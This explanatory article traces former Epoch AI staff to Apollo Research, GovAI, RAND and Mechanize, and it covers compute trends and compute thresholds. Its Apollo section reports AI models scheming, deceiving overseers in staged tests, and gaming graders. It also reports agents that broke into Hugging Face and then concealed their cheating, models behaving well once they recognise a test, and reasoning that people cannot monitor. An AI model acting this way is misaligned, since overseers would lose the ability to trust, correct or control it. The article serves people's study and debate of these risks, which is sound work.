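# Where Epoch AI's former staff went: Apollo Research, GovAI, RAND, Mechanize and government

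## Epoch AI, its views and the people who left

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that collects data on artificial intelligence and uses it to forecast where the technology is going. Its staff estimate how much computing goes into training AI models, track data centre construction through satellite images and permits, count the chips that manufacturers sell, and test what new models can do. Governments, journalists and AI companies use the results. People with very different ideas about what to do next also use them, including several of Epoch's early staff. Marius Hobbhahn left to found Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden aims. Lennart Heim works on governing AI through computing power. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett started Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work.

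Epoch AI began as a group of volunteers who started gathering figures on machine-learning models in 2021, according to its *Making sense of AI*. They turned the group into an organisation in 2022, after the success of a paper on computing trends. Its seven founding members were Jaime Sevilla, Besiroglu, Heim, Pablo Villalobos, Edu Roldán, Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. In its founding announcement, Epoch AI set out to clarify when and how "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. It planned to measure past trends in machine learning and use them in forecasting models built with tools from economics and statistics.

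In *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, a TIME profile of Sevilla, Henshall (2024) compared the state of AI forecasting to a world that planned for climate change using the guesses of pundits and chief executives instead of climate science.

Epoch has since grown a good deal, to 21 full-time staff and $5 million in spending in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026). It had operated under another organisation's legal umbrella until early that year, when it became an independent nonprofit with its own board. Most of its money comes from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly named Open Philanthropy, which also funds a lot of work on AI safety. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants from the foundation totalling almost $48 million, of which $22.7 million arrived in October 2026. Epoch also sells research and consulting, and its clients have included OpenAI,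 Google DeepMind, xAI, the hedge fund Bridgewater and several government bodies.

### Training compute and the 2022 paper

Much of Epoch's work relies on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for decimals. Researchers like the measure because it is easier to quantify than the other two main ingredients of AI progress, data and better algorithms, and because earlier work had linked models' abilities to the scale of their training.

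In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) compiled training-compute estimates for 123 milestone systems, going back to 1952. They plotted the base-10 logarithm of compute against publication date and fitted straight lines. A slope of *b* means that compute multiplies by 10^*b* each year and doubles every 12 × log₁₀(2) / *b* months. For example, a slope of 0.7 means that compute grows fivefold a year and doubles about every five months.

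They found three trends, which the table compares with the current estimate from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The yearly growth factors in the first three rows follow from the doubling times.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19 systems from before deep learning | 21.3 months | 1.5× |
| 2010 to 2022 | 72 systems of ordinary scale | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
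| September 2015 to 2022 | 16 large-scale systems | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
| Since 2020 | Frontier language models | 5.2 months | 5× |

Until about 2010, training compute grew roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, brought much faster growth. In late 2015, large companies began to train models using compute far above the existing trend, starting with DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo.

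Sevilla and colleagues explained why earlier estimates disagreed by separating the largest models from the rest. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI had found from 15 systems that compute doubled every 3.4 months. In 2021, Alex Lyzhov argued that growth had stalled, because GPT-3, the biggest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as the biggest model of 2017. Both estimates relied on few data points and assumed a single trend. A line that runs from ordinary models in 2012 to the largest models in 2018 is too steep because it includes the jump in compute between the two groups, while a line that starts among the largest models misses that jump.

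This explanation is sensible, but it depends on a distinction that the researchers themselves treat as uncertain in their paper. They chose the large-scale models by intuition and afterwards justified the choice with a statistical threshold. Their descriptions of the gap range from tenfold to a thousandfold. They also warned that the slower growth among the large-scale models, based on 16 models, might be noise.

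Later data support that last warning. The large-scale trend had reached about 8 × 10²³ FLOP by early 2022. In September 2026, the largest known training run in Epoch AI's figures was that of xAI's Grok 4, a July 2025 model, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 600 times more in three and a half years, whereas doubling every ten months would have given an increase of less than 20 times. Epoch's 90% interval for current growth at the frontier is fourfold to sixfold a year. The comparison is slightly inexact because the newer series covers only language models and the older one also included game-playing systems, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

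Six of the seven founders, all but the software engineer Roldán, wrote the 2022 paper. Most were not yet formally working together. Sevilla was at the University of Aberdeen, Heim at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Besiroglu at MIT, Hobbhahn at Tübingen, Villalobos at the Complutense University of Madrid and Ho at St Andrews. Four of the six have since left Epoch for work based on beliefs about AI that differ considerably from one another.

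### Who left and who stayed

Epoch has edited its founding announcement since 2022. The text now gives Heim's "primary role" as a post at RAND, the American policy research organisation, although he was at GovAI when the compute paper came out. The other job descriptions in the announcement may also date from after the founding, and Hobbhahn's entry as a research fellow has no dates.

| Person | Role at Epoch | Full-time or part-time | Dates at Epoch | Next post | Latest known post, December 2026 |
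|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marius Hobbhahn | Co-founder, research fellow | Unclear | From 2022; end date unclear | Apollo Research | Apollo Research |
| Lennart Heim | Co-founder, strategy specialist | Part-time, beside a main job elsewhere | From 2022; end date unclear | GovAI, then RAND | RAND |
| Tamay Besiroglu | Co-founder, associate director | Probably full-time | 2022 to spring 2025 | Mechanize | Co-founder and chief executive, Mechanize |
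| Ege Erdil | Researcher | Probably full-time | Start date unclear; to spring 2025 | Mechanize | Co-founder, Mechanize |
| Matthew Barnett | Staff researcher | Probably full-time | Start date unclear; left by April 2025 | Mechanize | Co-founder, Mechanize |

Heim is the hardest to describe as having left Epoch, because it was a side role for him from the start and his career at GovAI and RAND ran alongside it. The evidence for his current job is also the weakest. Just Security's *Lennart Heim* and The Wire China's *Lennart Heim*, two author biographies online in the summer of 2026, both list him as leading compute research at RAND, but outlets rarely update these biographies when a contributor changes jobs.

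The Mechanize departures are easier to date. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) signed the company's announcement on 17 April. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025), published in Fortune, reported that Barnett had already left Epoch by then, while Besiroglu and Erdil meant to stay "for another month or so". Sevilla wrote in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (June 2025) that Besiroglu and three other employees had left to create Mechanize. Only three people had signed the announcement, and Sevilla did not name the fourth. The three signatories were still on Mechanize's leadership list on the jobs site Welcome to the Jungle in March 2026.

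Villalobos is the other founder who left. GovAI's *Pablo Villalobos* describes him as a research scholar who works on threat modelling, which means spelling out how AI could cause serious harm. At Epoch he studied the scaling of language models and improvements in algorithms. His move has drawn far less attention than the founding of Mechanize. Of the four founders who left, two have worked at GovAI and a third runs a safety organisation.

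Sevilla, Ho and Roldán stayed at Epoch AI. The March and April 2026 versions of *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* list all three. Sevilla, formerly director, is now chief executive, the title given in Epoch AI's *Jaime Sevilla* in December 2026. Between March and April, the communications manager was dropped from the team list and a researcher and a software engineer were added, which looks like ordinary turnover.

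There is no documented case of anyone moving from Epoch to a government body, including the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government; its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation; and the EU AI Office, which oversees the largest models under European law. Besiroglu consulted for the UK government before Epoch existed. RAND does much of its research for the US government but is not part of it.

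Epoch has worked with these government bodies under contract. It provided technical consultations to the EU AI Office in 2026 and to the British science and technology department in 2024 and 2025. The UK AI Security Institute also paid for a study, which it republished as *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. For the study, Epoch asked researchers how soon AI might take over AI research and how to measure it. As far as anyone can show, Epoch's former staff have gone to nonprofits and a start-up rather than to government.

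### What "Epoch's view" can mean

People who refer to "Epoch's view" mix up what the institute publishes, what its director thinks and what its staff think. When Mechanize launched, many people reacted as though Epoch had changed sides, which presumes that Epoch had a side.

Epoch AI's published findings are mostly measurements, such as the fivefold yearly growth in training compute, but some are much more speculative. GATE, an economic model from March 2025, describes a feedback loop in which investment in AI hardware and research automates more tasks, automation raises output, and the extra output funds more investment. In the model, this can lead to explosive growth, with more than a fifth of the economy's yearly output reinvested in AI. Epoch AI presents GATE as a framework that still needs to be calibrated against real data before it can give realistic predictions. Individual authors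 also use Epoch AI's newsletter for commentary and sometimes for open speculation.

The findings are also partly the work of people who left. Erdil is the first author of GATE, and Besiroglu, Barnett, Sevilla, Ho and Roldán are among its other authors. The model came out less than a month before Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett announced Mechanize, a company to automate the economy. Comparing the Mechanize founders' views with Epoch's published work on automation therefore means comparing them partly with their own work.

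Epoch takes no position on whether AI progress is good. In *What is Epoch?*, Sevilla called the institute "decidedly neutral" and said it makes no policy recommendations. For example, Epoch might estimate how many developers a compute threshold would cover, meaning an amount of training compute above which a model's developer has legal duties. It might also point out that a law meant for only a few developers would have to raise the threshold over time. But it would not advise a government to pass the law or drop it.

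Epoch AI's neutrality applies to the aims of its work rather than the effects. It accepts that some of its projects speed AI development up and others slow it down, and defends them by saying that their main aim is public understanding. FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned, was the hardest test of this position. OpenAI owned most of the problems and was the only AI company with access to them, and Epoch at first disclosed the funding only to contributors who asked. Sevilla later called that a mistake and promised to name the funders of future benchmarks from the start.

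Epoch was already weighing such effects when it was small. In the online discussion after the 2022 announcement, a team member recalled that the group had dropped a project or cut information from an article at least three times, partly to avoid drawing attention to a topic. The same person thought that people worried about AI safety had become too secretive, and that articles on scaling would hardly push big companies to invest more because the incentives were already huge.

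Sevilla's own opinions are much more definite than the institute's. In public posts in April 2025, during the argument over Mechanize, he wrote that "on net I support faster development of AI", so that people could benefit from it earlier. He was not very worried about violent AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. He did worry about concentration of power, and about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI takes over their economic and political roles. He explained that he had helped to start Epoch partly to get more evidence on AI risk, and that he had grown more sceptical of that risk as he learned more, though he had often changed his mind.

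Part of his reasoning was personal. He wrote that whether an AI-driven boom came in ten years or in twenty could make a big difference to the health of some of his older relatives. Even if someone convinced him that waiting 100 years would cut the chance of AI being bad for the world from 15% to 1%, he would refuse, because nearly everyone he knows would be dead by then, though he would seriously consider it for a hundredfold cut in the risk. The 15% was hypothetical, not his own estimate, and he doubted that the world faces such a choice. The example shows how much weight he puts on people alive today. Someone who gives future generations equal weight could accept all his forecasts and still want to go slower.

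He said at the time that these views were his own, not those of his employees or the organisation. In June 2025 he wrote that the staff, like the wider AI community, were split on whether advancing AI will benefit society. He gave no numbers, so the split could be even or there could be only a few dissenters.

People connected to Epoch seem to hold a wide range of views. One of its two research advisers in 2026 was Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research is automated within a few years, possibly with catastrophic results. Sevilla has said that he disagrees with the perspectives of both *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay predicting a rapid race to superintelligence. He pointed out, with some satisfaction, that both rely heavily on Epoch's data. Aschenbrenner gave Epoch $200,000 for a pilot benchmark in January 2025.

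Since the spring of 2025 Sevilla has published more on how fast AI will advance than on how dangerous it is. That September he and his Epoch colleague Yafah Edelman recorded a forecast of AI progress to 2040 that included automated coding and 10% economic growth, with very wide uncertainty after 2035. His articles since then cover whether AI companies can turn a profit, whether developers could spread a training run across distant sites, and, in May 2026, whether demand for AI is growing faster than the computing power to serve it.

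## Marius Hobbhahn and Apollo Research: testing models for hidden aims

Marius Hobbhahn worked part-time at Epoch AI from June 2022 to April 2023, while finishing a doctorate in machine learning at Tübingen, and started Apollo Research the following month. These dates come from his website, as Epoch's staff entry for him is undated. Epoch described his job as building models of AI timelines and of takeoff, meaning how quickly AI would go from matching people to far surpassing them.

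### Research on chips at Epoch

In 2022 Hobbhahn and Besiroglu wrote two studies of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most AI training. Both dealt with growth in the amount of compute each dollar buys, which can increase training compute even when developers don't spend more.

Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* merged two datasets covering 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The number of operations per second that a dollar bought doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. It doubled every 2.07 years among 26 GPUs common in machine-learning research, but the researchers suspected that this partly reflected labs buying better chips. They settled on about 2.5 years, the same rate Ajeya Cotra had used in a 2020 forecast of transformative AI. They found no support for "Huang's law", a claim by Nvidia's chief executive that implies a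 doubling roughly every 13 months.

The second study, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, estimated how long GPUs could keep improving. Using data on 1,948 GPUs, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found that transistor size and the number of cores, the units on a chip that calculate in parallel, explained almost all past progress. They assumed that transistors could not shrink below about 0.7 nanometres and that each core would always need some minimum number of transistors. They extended both trends until each reached its limit, then held it flat. Across 1,000 runs with different values for the limits, the median dates were 2030 for the transistor limit and 2033 for the core limit. Progress stopped between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second. The projection left out three-dimensional chip designs and entirely new kinds of hardware.

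Chips have since become cheaper faster than the first study would suggest. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu had thought a doubling time under two years implausible for the period they studied. However, the newer measure covers only AI chips, gives more weight to those that sell well and adjusts for different number formats, while the 2022 studies counted 32-bit operations. The second study also excluded tensor cores, the specialised circuits that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI training. The old trend may still hold for the performance it measured, but anyone who used it to forecast the cost of training would have been too pessimistic.

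### Apollo's founding, funding and legal form

None of this work was about the aims AI models might have. Hobbhahn had come to that subject separately, through a research programme in which Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, mentored him on deceptive alignment. This is the idea that a model might behave well during training only because it expects its developers to change it if it doesn't.

*Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, beren and colleagues, 2023) introduced a London organisation built around that worry. In its founding statement, Apollo Research (2023) called deception one of the most important steps in many scenarios of AI catastrophe and said that detecting it was the most tractable part of the problem. The founders planned research on evaluation, meaning structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and on interpretability, which tries to work out what is happening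 inside a model. They wanted to audit the leading companies' models and help lawmakers write rules for such audits.

Apollo began as a project of Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit that was also Epoch's first legal sponsor. Open Philanthropy, which also funded Epoch, granted Apollo $1,535,480 in June 2023 (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, 2023) and later another $2,178,700 (*Apollo Research General Support*).

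In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Its leaders expected demand for safety work to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply. The investment firm 50Y led the first funding round, and philanthropy still pays for some of the research and governance work. Two of the six seats on the planned board are for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first of these directors is Daniel Kokotajlo, who also advises Epoch.

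The company now sells tools for monitoring AI coding agents, and its first target customers include the developers whose models it tests, which is an obvious conflict of interest. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out pay that depends on results, and grants or investments from companies whose models Apollo tests. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer out of that developer's evaluations. These rules are sensible, but Apollo still generally asks the developer to pay a market rate for the test, and, as has long been true of financial auditors, an evaluator that wants to be hired again has some reason to keep its client happy.

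### What counts as scheming

In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) described scheming as models knowingly deceiving people to pursue their own goals, while concealing their true capabilities and intentions. A model is scheming only if it has an aim that its developers did not intend and hides that aim.

Suppose a company asks a model to prepare its accounts. If the model adds up a column wrongly, that is an error. If it refers to a plausible but nonexistent invoice without any plan to mislead, it has hallucinated. If an automatic checker looks only at the final total, and the model enters the expected number without doing the sums or hiding that it skipped them, it is openly gaming the grader. If it favours one supplier for reasons of its own and writes a false explanation to hide this from the accountant, it is scheming.

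In practice the last two are hard to distinguish, because a model that games a grader may then cover it up. It can also be hard to show that a false statement was deliberate, because researchers often rely on the model's written reasoning, which may be incomplete.

### The argument for outside testers

Apollo argues that training could give a capable model aims that nobody intended, and that the model could have reason to hide them, since developers who found out would probably retrain it. Ordinary tests would miss these aims because they measure how a model behaves when people are checking, and a scheming model would behave well then. So someone has to build tests specifically for hidden aims, and Apollo thinks people outside the company that made the model should be involved.

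That last step needs more support than the others, because developers can build such tests themselves and know their own models better. Part of the answer is that outside testers are independent, and Apollo also now wants them to have much better access. In a summary of its September 2026 case for "embedded evaluators", who would work inside a company with the same access as its employees, Apollo argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught problems that arose much earlier in development. In November 2026 Apollo described a pilot with OpenAI in which six evaluators would spend four months on training, evaluations and internal use of models, and publish reports. This goes well beyond a short test before release, though people who work inside a company for months may find it harder to stay independent of it.

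Critics object that the tests are contrived. In December 2024 Apollo reported that several leading models sometimes deceived their overseers in staged scenarios, and much of the later evidence has come from similar set-ups. Researchers typically give a model a goal, then add conflicting instructions, a threat of shutdown or a chance to evade oversight. CSIS, a Washington think tank that describes this method in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, considers the results alarming but easy to misread. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute were harsher in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on scheming to the 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers relied too much on anecdotes and saw human traits that were not there.

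Apollo's founders wanted to demonstrate what models can do, partly because they thought nobody, themselves included, had an accurate picture. Apollo has never claimed that a staged test measures how often a model would scheme in normal use. That is a fair defence of the early tests, but it means a high score in a strange scenario is weak evidence about everyday risk.

There is now some evidence from outside such scenarios. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported testimony on an incident in July 2026. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, and around 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said that the agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to conceal it.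 The objection that the scenario was contrived to produce deception is much weaker here, because OpenAI was trying to measure hacking skill, although a hacking exercise is still very different from office work.

### Models that notice the test

A harder problem for Apollo is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. As models get better at recognising tests, good behaviour in a test becomes weaker evidence that a model has no hidden aims.

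In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 to read and reason about written rules against covert action before responding. Covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test, served as a stand-in for scheming. Across 26 evaluations that differed a lot from the training and included more than 180 environments, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

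The cause of the fall is less clear. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers altered this reasoning, covert actions became rarer if the change made the model more aware of being tested and more common if it made the model less aware. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognizing tests. They also trained a hidden goal into a model before giving it the anti-scheming training, which mostly, but not entirely, stopped the model from pursuing that goal.

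In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) tried to get around the problem by changing what a model believes and watching whether its behaviour follows. They were looking for reward-seeking, doing whatever the model believes its grader rewards. If researchers teach a model that its grader likes one style of code and the model starts writing in that style, it may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users want that style too. So the researchers taught the model two opposing beliefs, that the grader wants one thing and that the users or developers want another. The model's behaviour then shows which of them it is following.

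They instilled the beliefs by training the model further on synthetic documents that presented those beliefs as fact. The test itself doesn't have to mention a grader, so the model has less to notice. When they applied the method to versions of o3 from different stages of a single training run without safety training, later versions sided more with the grader.

This seems a real advance on asking a model what it would do or waiting for it to misbehave. But the o3 result comes from one run, and from versions that OpenAI did not release in that form. A model can also seek reward openly, without scheming, but the worry is that it would have a motive to deceive whenever deception earned more reward.

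The work on reward-seeking fits a change of direction at Apollo. In its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research made a "science of scheming" its first priority and evaluations of current models its second, because those evaluations "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". It now studies how longer tasks in training and models' growing awareness of their situation affect behaviour. The main questions are whether future models will have unintended preferences by default and whether training against those preferences will fail.

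### Timelines, risk and the difference from Sevilla

In *What's the short timeline plan?*, a January 2025 essay, Hobbhahn called it plausible that AI could replace a top researcher at a leading AI company by 2027. He was alarmed that nobody had published a detailed plan for this. He asked what a company should do if it accepted the forecast but would tolerate a delay of no more than three months. He thought it had to, at a minimum, keep its models from being stolen and ensure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research was not successfully scheming. He gave high priority to keeping models reasoning in language that people can read.

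By the time he testified to the Senate in September 2026, Hobbhahn thought this measure was already failing. A senator asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could not clearly interpret, and he answered, "Minus 12 months." According to Liu, he explained that the year before, researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English, and that they had no reliable way to monitor such a system. He also said companies could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years. His dates have moved little since the 2025 essay, although both times he was describing what could happen rather than what probably would.

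Hobbhahn called the recent incidents "our warning shots" and asked for independent evaluations throughout development, stronger monitoring and models whose reasoning people can still inspect. In April 2025, Sevilla wrote that he was not very worried about violent AI takeover and, on balance, wanted faster progress. Hobbhahn clearly considers loss of control more likely, but neither gave a probability in these statements, so the size of the gap is unknown. Sevilla was also writing more than a year before the Hugging Face incident and may have changed his mind since.

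They agree that trends are worth measuring. Hobbhahn began his case to the Senate with the kind of figures Epoch might publish. Anthropic's Claude, asked to speed up the code for training a small model, made it 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. He has also kept forecasting. Meserole (2026), in *Meserole CIP AI Security Landscape Testimony*, cited a paper on the future capabilities of AI agents that Hobbhahn wrote with three co-authors after leaving Epoch.

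Hobbhahn, though, thinks such measurements are not enough. A chart of training compute can suggest when a model will be able to do a researcher's job, but not whether it will hide things from the people it works for. Sevilla has kept Epoch to supplying evidence and leaves others to decide what to do, while Hobbhahn founded an organisation that tests models and asks for specific safeguards. But Apollo's new research agenda is closer to Epoch's method than its early tests were, because it also tries to project a trend onto future models. Apollo's task is harder, since researchers can estimate training compute from the number of chips and the hours they ran, but they have no agreed unit for measuring hidden aims.

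## Lennart Heim at GovAI and RAND: governing AI through computing power

Training compute has an agreed unit, and Lennart Heim has spent most of his career in AI policy arguing that governments should make use of it. His interest in the subject predates Epoch. Heim (2021) discussed it in *Compute governance and conclusions*, the third part of an online series on compute and transformative AI.

Heim held his Epoch role alongside his job at GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy. He moved to RAND in 2024, and GovAI kept him on as an adjunct fellow. In 2025, while at RAND, he still described himself as a strategy specialist at Epoch, but he now describes his Epoch work in the past tense.

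He has since also left RAND, where he led the compute team and taught AI policy at the graduate school. The Just Security biography that places him there is out of date. Heim now calls himself an independent researcher and regularly advises governments and AI companies. He is working on China's chip industry, how society can adapt to more capable AI, and getting AI to do some of the work of AI policy.

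### Why chips are easier to control than algorithms

Compute governance means using control over AI chips, or knowledge of who has them and how they use them, as a means of policy. The fullest case for it comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The 19 authors worked at universities, think tanks and OpenAI. Their argument goes roughly like this:

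1. Training the most capable models takes an enormous amount of compute.
2. Outsiders can detect training on this scale, because it often needs thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that draws a lot of power.
3. Governments can keep chips from people, because chips are physical objects. Data and algorithms are much harder to withhold, since anyone who has them can copy them.
4. Regulators can count chips and the operations they perform.
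5. A handful of companies dominate key steps in making AI chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML, for example, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.
6. So governments can use compute to see who is building advanced AI, to influence who gets to build it, and to enforce rules.

The conclusion is fairly modest, and the authors disagreed about which policies would be desirable. Their examples range from requiring companies to report large training runs to building chips that physically can't connect to too many others. Someone could accept all six steps and still want only the reporting requirement.

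Heim was more specific in a podcast interview, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). He thought that fewer than 100 organisations worldwide, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months at a time. He wanted a registry of everyone with more than 5,000 chips, and some knowledge of who was using a lot of them. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could do much of the checking. They can also cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government has little control over a chip once it has gone abroad. He also raised a more far-reaching idea, an international "compute bank" of data centres run by a new agency, similar to proposals for a shared bank of nuclear fuel.

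A registry starting at 5,000 chips would cover far more organisations today than it would have in 2023. The number of chips that marks out an unusual project keeps rising, so any rule based on a chip threshold needs regular updating.

### Efficiency, privacy and insecure hardware

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Heim, was most worried about better algorithms. If training keeps getting more efficient, a model that once needed a supercomputer to train may eventually need only a home computer, and no government could monitor all of those without being extremely intrusive. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take about 1.6 × 10²³ in four years. Cheaper chips would reduce the cost further.

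Heim had two replies. He argued that the approach buys time, since the compute going into the largest models was growing faster than efficiency. He also argued, with Konstantin Pilz and Nicholas Brown, that efficiency helps the biggest spenders too. More groups can reproduce what the leaders did a few years ago, but the leaders use the same improvements to move further ahead and may be able to use their better models for defence.

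The second reply works better for some dangers than others. A bank with a much better model than its attackers can probably fix its software before they break in. But if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a better model in the government's hands would help little unless it led to vaccines or detection in time. Heim seems to accept these limits. In a later paper on how society can adapt to advanced AI, he and his co-authors wrote that restricting which systems people build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

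Developers might also split a training run across several sites so that no single site stands out. This shouldn't defeat a registry that counts all the chips a company owns or rents, although a large network of small owners would be harder to deal with.

Privacy is a more serious problem. Cloud companies generally don't know what their customers are computing, and the customers rely on this. Heim's example was Netflix, which rents computers from Amazon even though Amazon runs a competing video service. He thought regulators could do much of their job knowing only how many chips a customer used and for how many hours. Collecting that information is much less intrusive than inspecting code, but regulators couldn't tell from it whether the customer was training a dangerous model or a harmless one, and a regulator who found suspiciously heavy use would want to know more.

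Sastry and colleagues proposed leaving small-scale and non-AI computing alone, and using these controls only for risks that justify acting in advance. They also warned that compute governance could concentrate power. In the interview Heim said he might want data centres to have "a big red off switch". Somebody would have to control that switch, which is a problem for anyone who, like Sevilla, worries more about concentrated power than about violent AI takeover.

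Some proposals would build the controls into the chips themselves. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes one such bill in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify that chips stay in authorised locations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) objects that such policies assume hardware controls are feasible without demonstrating it. Heim had been making a similar point to policymakers, who he complained "just always love hardware". He told them that chips are not secure and that a person who physically holds one can tamper with it. He preferred to rely on existing security methods and to keep chips in well-run data centres that customers reach only over the internet.

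### How a measurement becomes a legal threshold

Compute thresholds, which are legal cutoffs based on training compute, need none of this special hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defended them as an "initial filter" for finding models that deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. The figure is easy to calculate and hard to game, since using less compute generally produces a weaker model. Thresholds also spare small companies, which can't afford enough compute to reach them.

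But it is a crude guide to danger. Some models trained with a lot of compute pose little risk, and a small model specialised in a field such as biology could pose a great deal. So Heim and Koessler wanted the threshold to trigger notification and testing, and the test results to help determine which safeguards a developer needs.

For a standard language model, the calculation is short:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

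Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and the training algorithm performs about four more to calculate how to adjust that parameter.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Against 10²⁵ (EU) | Against 10²⁶ (US) |
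|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Below | Below |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Above | Below |

A regulator can check the answer against the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its full rated speed. Training the larger model in the table in ten weeks would therefore take about 19,000 of these chips at full speed, or nearly 48,000 at a more realistic 40% of that speed. A regulator would have reason to question a company that claimed to have trained it on 2,000 of them in the same time.

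Heim and Koessler recommend a counting method from a 2022 paper that Sevilla and Heim wrote with other Epoch founders, and they rely on Epoch for their estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began to apply in August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and there is still no general federal threshold. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses the same 10²⁶ figure and took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will follow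 in January 2027.

Lawmakers have not followed Heim's advice on which computing power to count. He and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, the large initial run, and not later steps such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They argued that these steps usually added around 1% to the total computing power, and that companies repeat them too often to keep measuring. The California law counts the later steps, as do the recitals of the EU Act, which explain how to read it.

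The lawmakers were probably right on this point. In July 2025, xAI announced that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". A rule that ignored reinforcement learning would miss a large part of the compute used to train some of the strongest models. Heim and Koessler's practical objection still has some force for small companies that adapt another developer's model, but much less for the developers the thresholds mainly target.

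The thresholds also become outdated quickly. Epoch counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the middle of 2025, and it estimates that training Grok 4 took 50 times the European threshold. Frontier training compute is growing fivefold a year, fast enough to cover the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds in about 17 months. Heim and Koessler thought a threshold might need to be raised, to avoid burdening developers whose models turn out to be fairly safe, or lowered, because better algorithms make smaller training runs more capable, but they did not settle which would matter more.

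### Export controls, electricity and China

At RAND, Heim worked a good deal on which countries should get advanced AI chips. The United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022, and Nvidia has responded by designing chips that just meet the rules. In *EMERGENCY POD*, an August 2025 ChinaTalk podcast, Heim described the H20, which Nvidia made for China after the 2023 controls, as part of a game in which "new chips get created right below those lines". The H20 is slow at arithmetic, which the rules limited, but its very fast memory helps a great deal when running a finished model.

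The computing power used to run models has become more important since developers began letting them reason at length before answering. This makes a threshold on training compute less informative, because a model may owe much of its ability to computing done after training. Export controls, if anything, become more useful, because a country with few chips might still train an excellent model but would struggle to run millions of copies.

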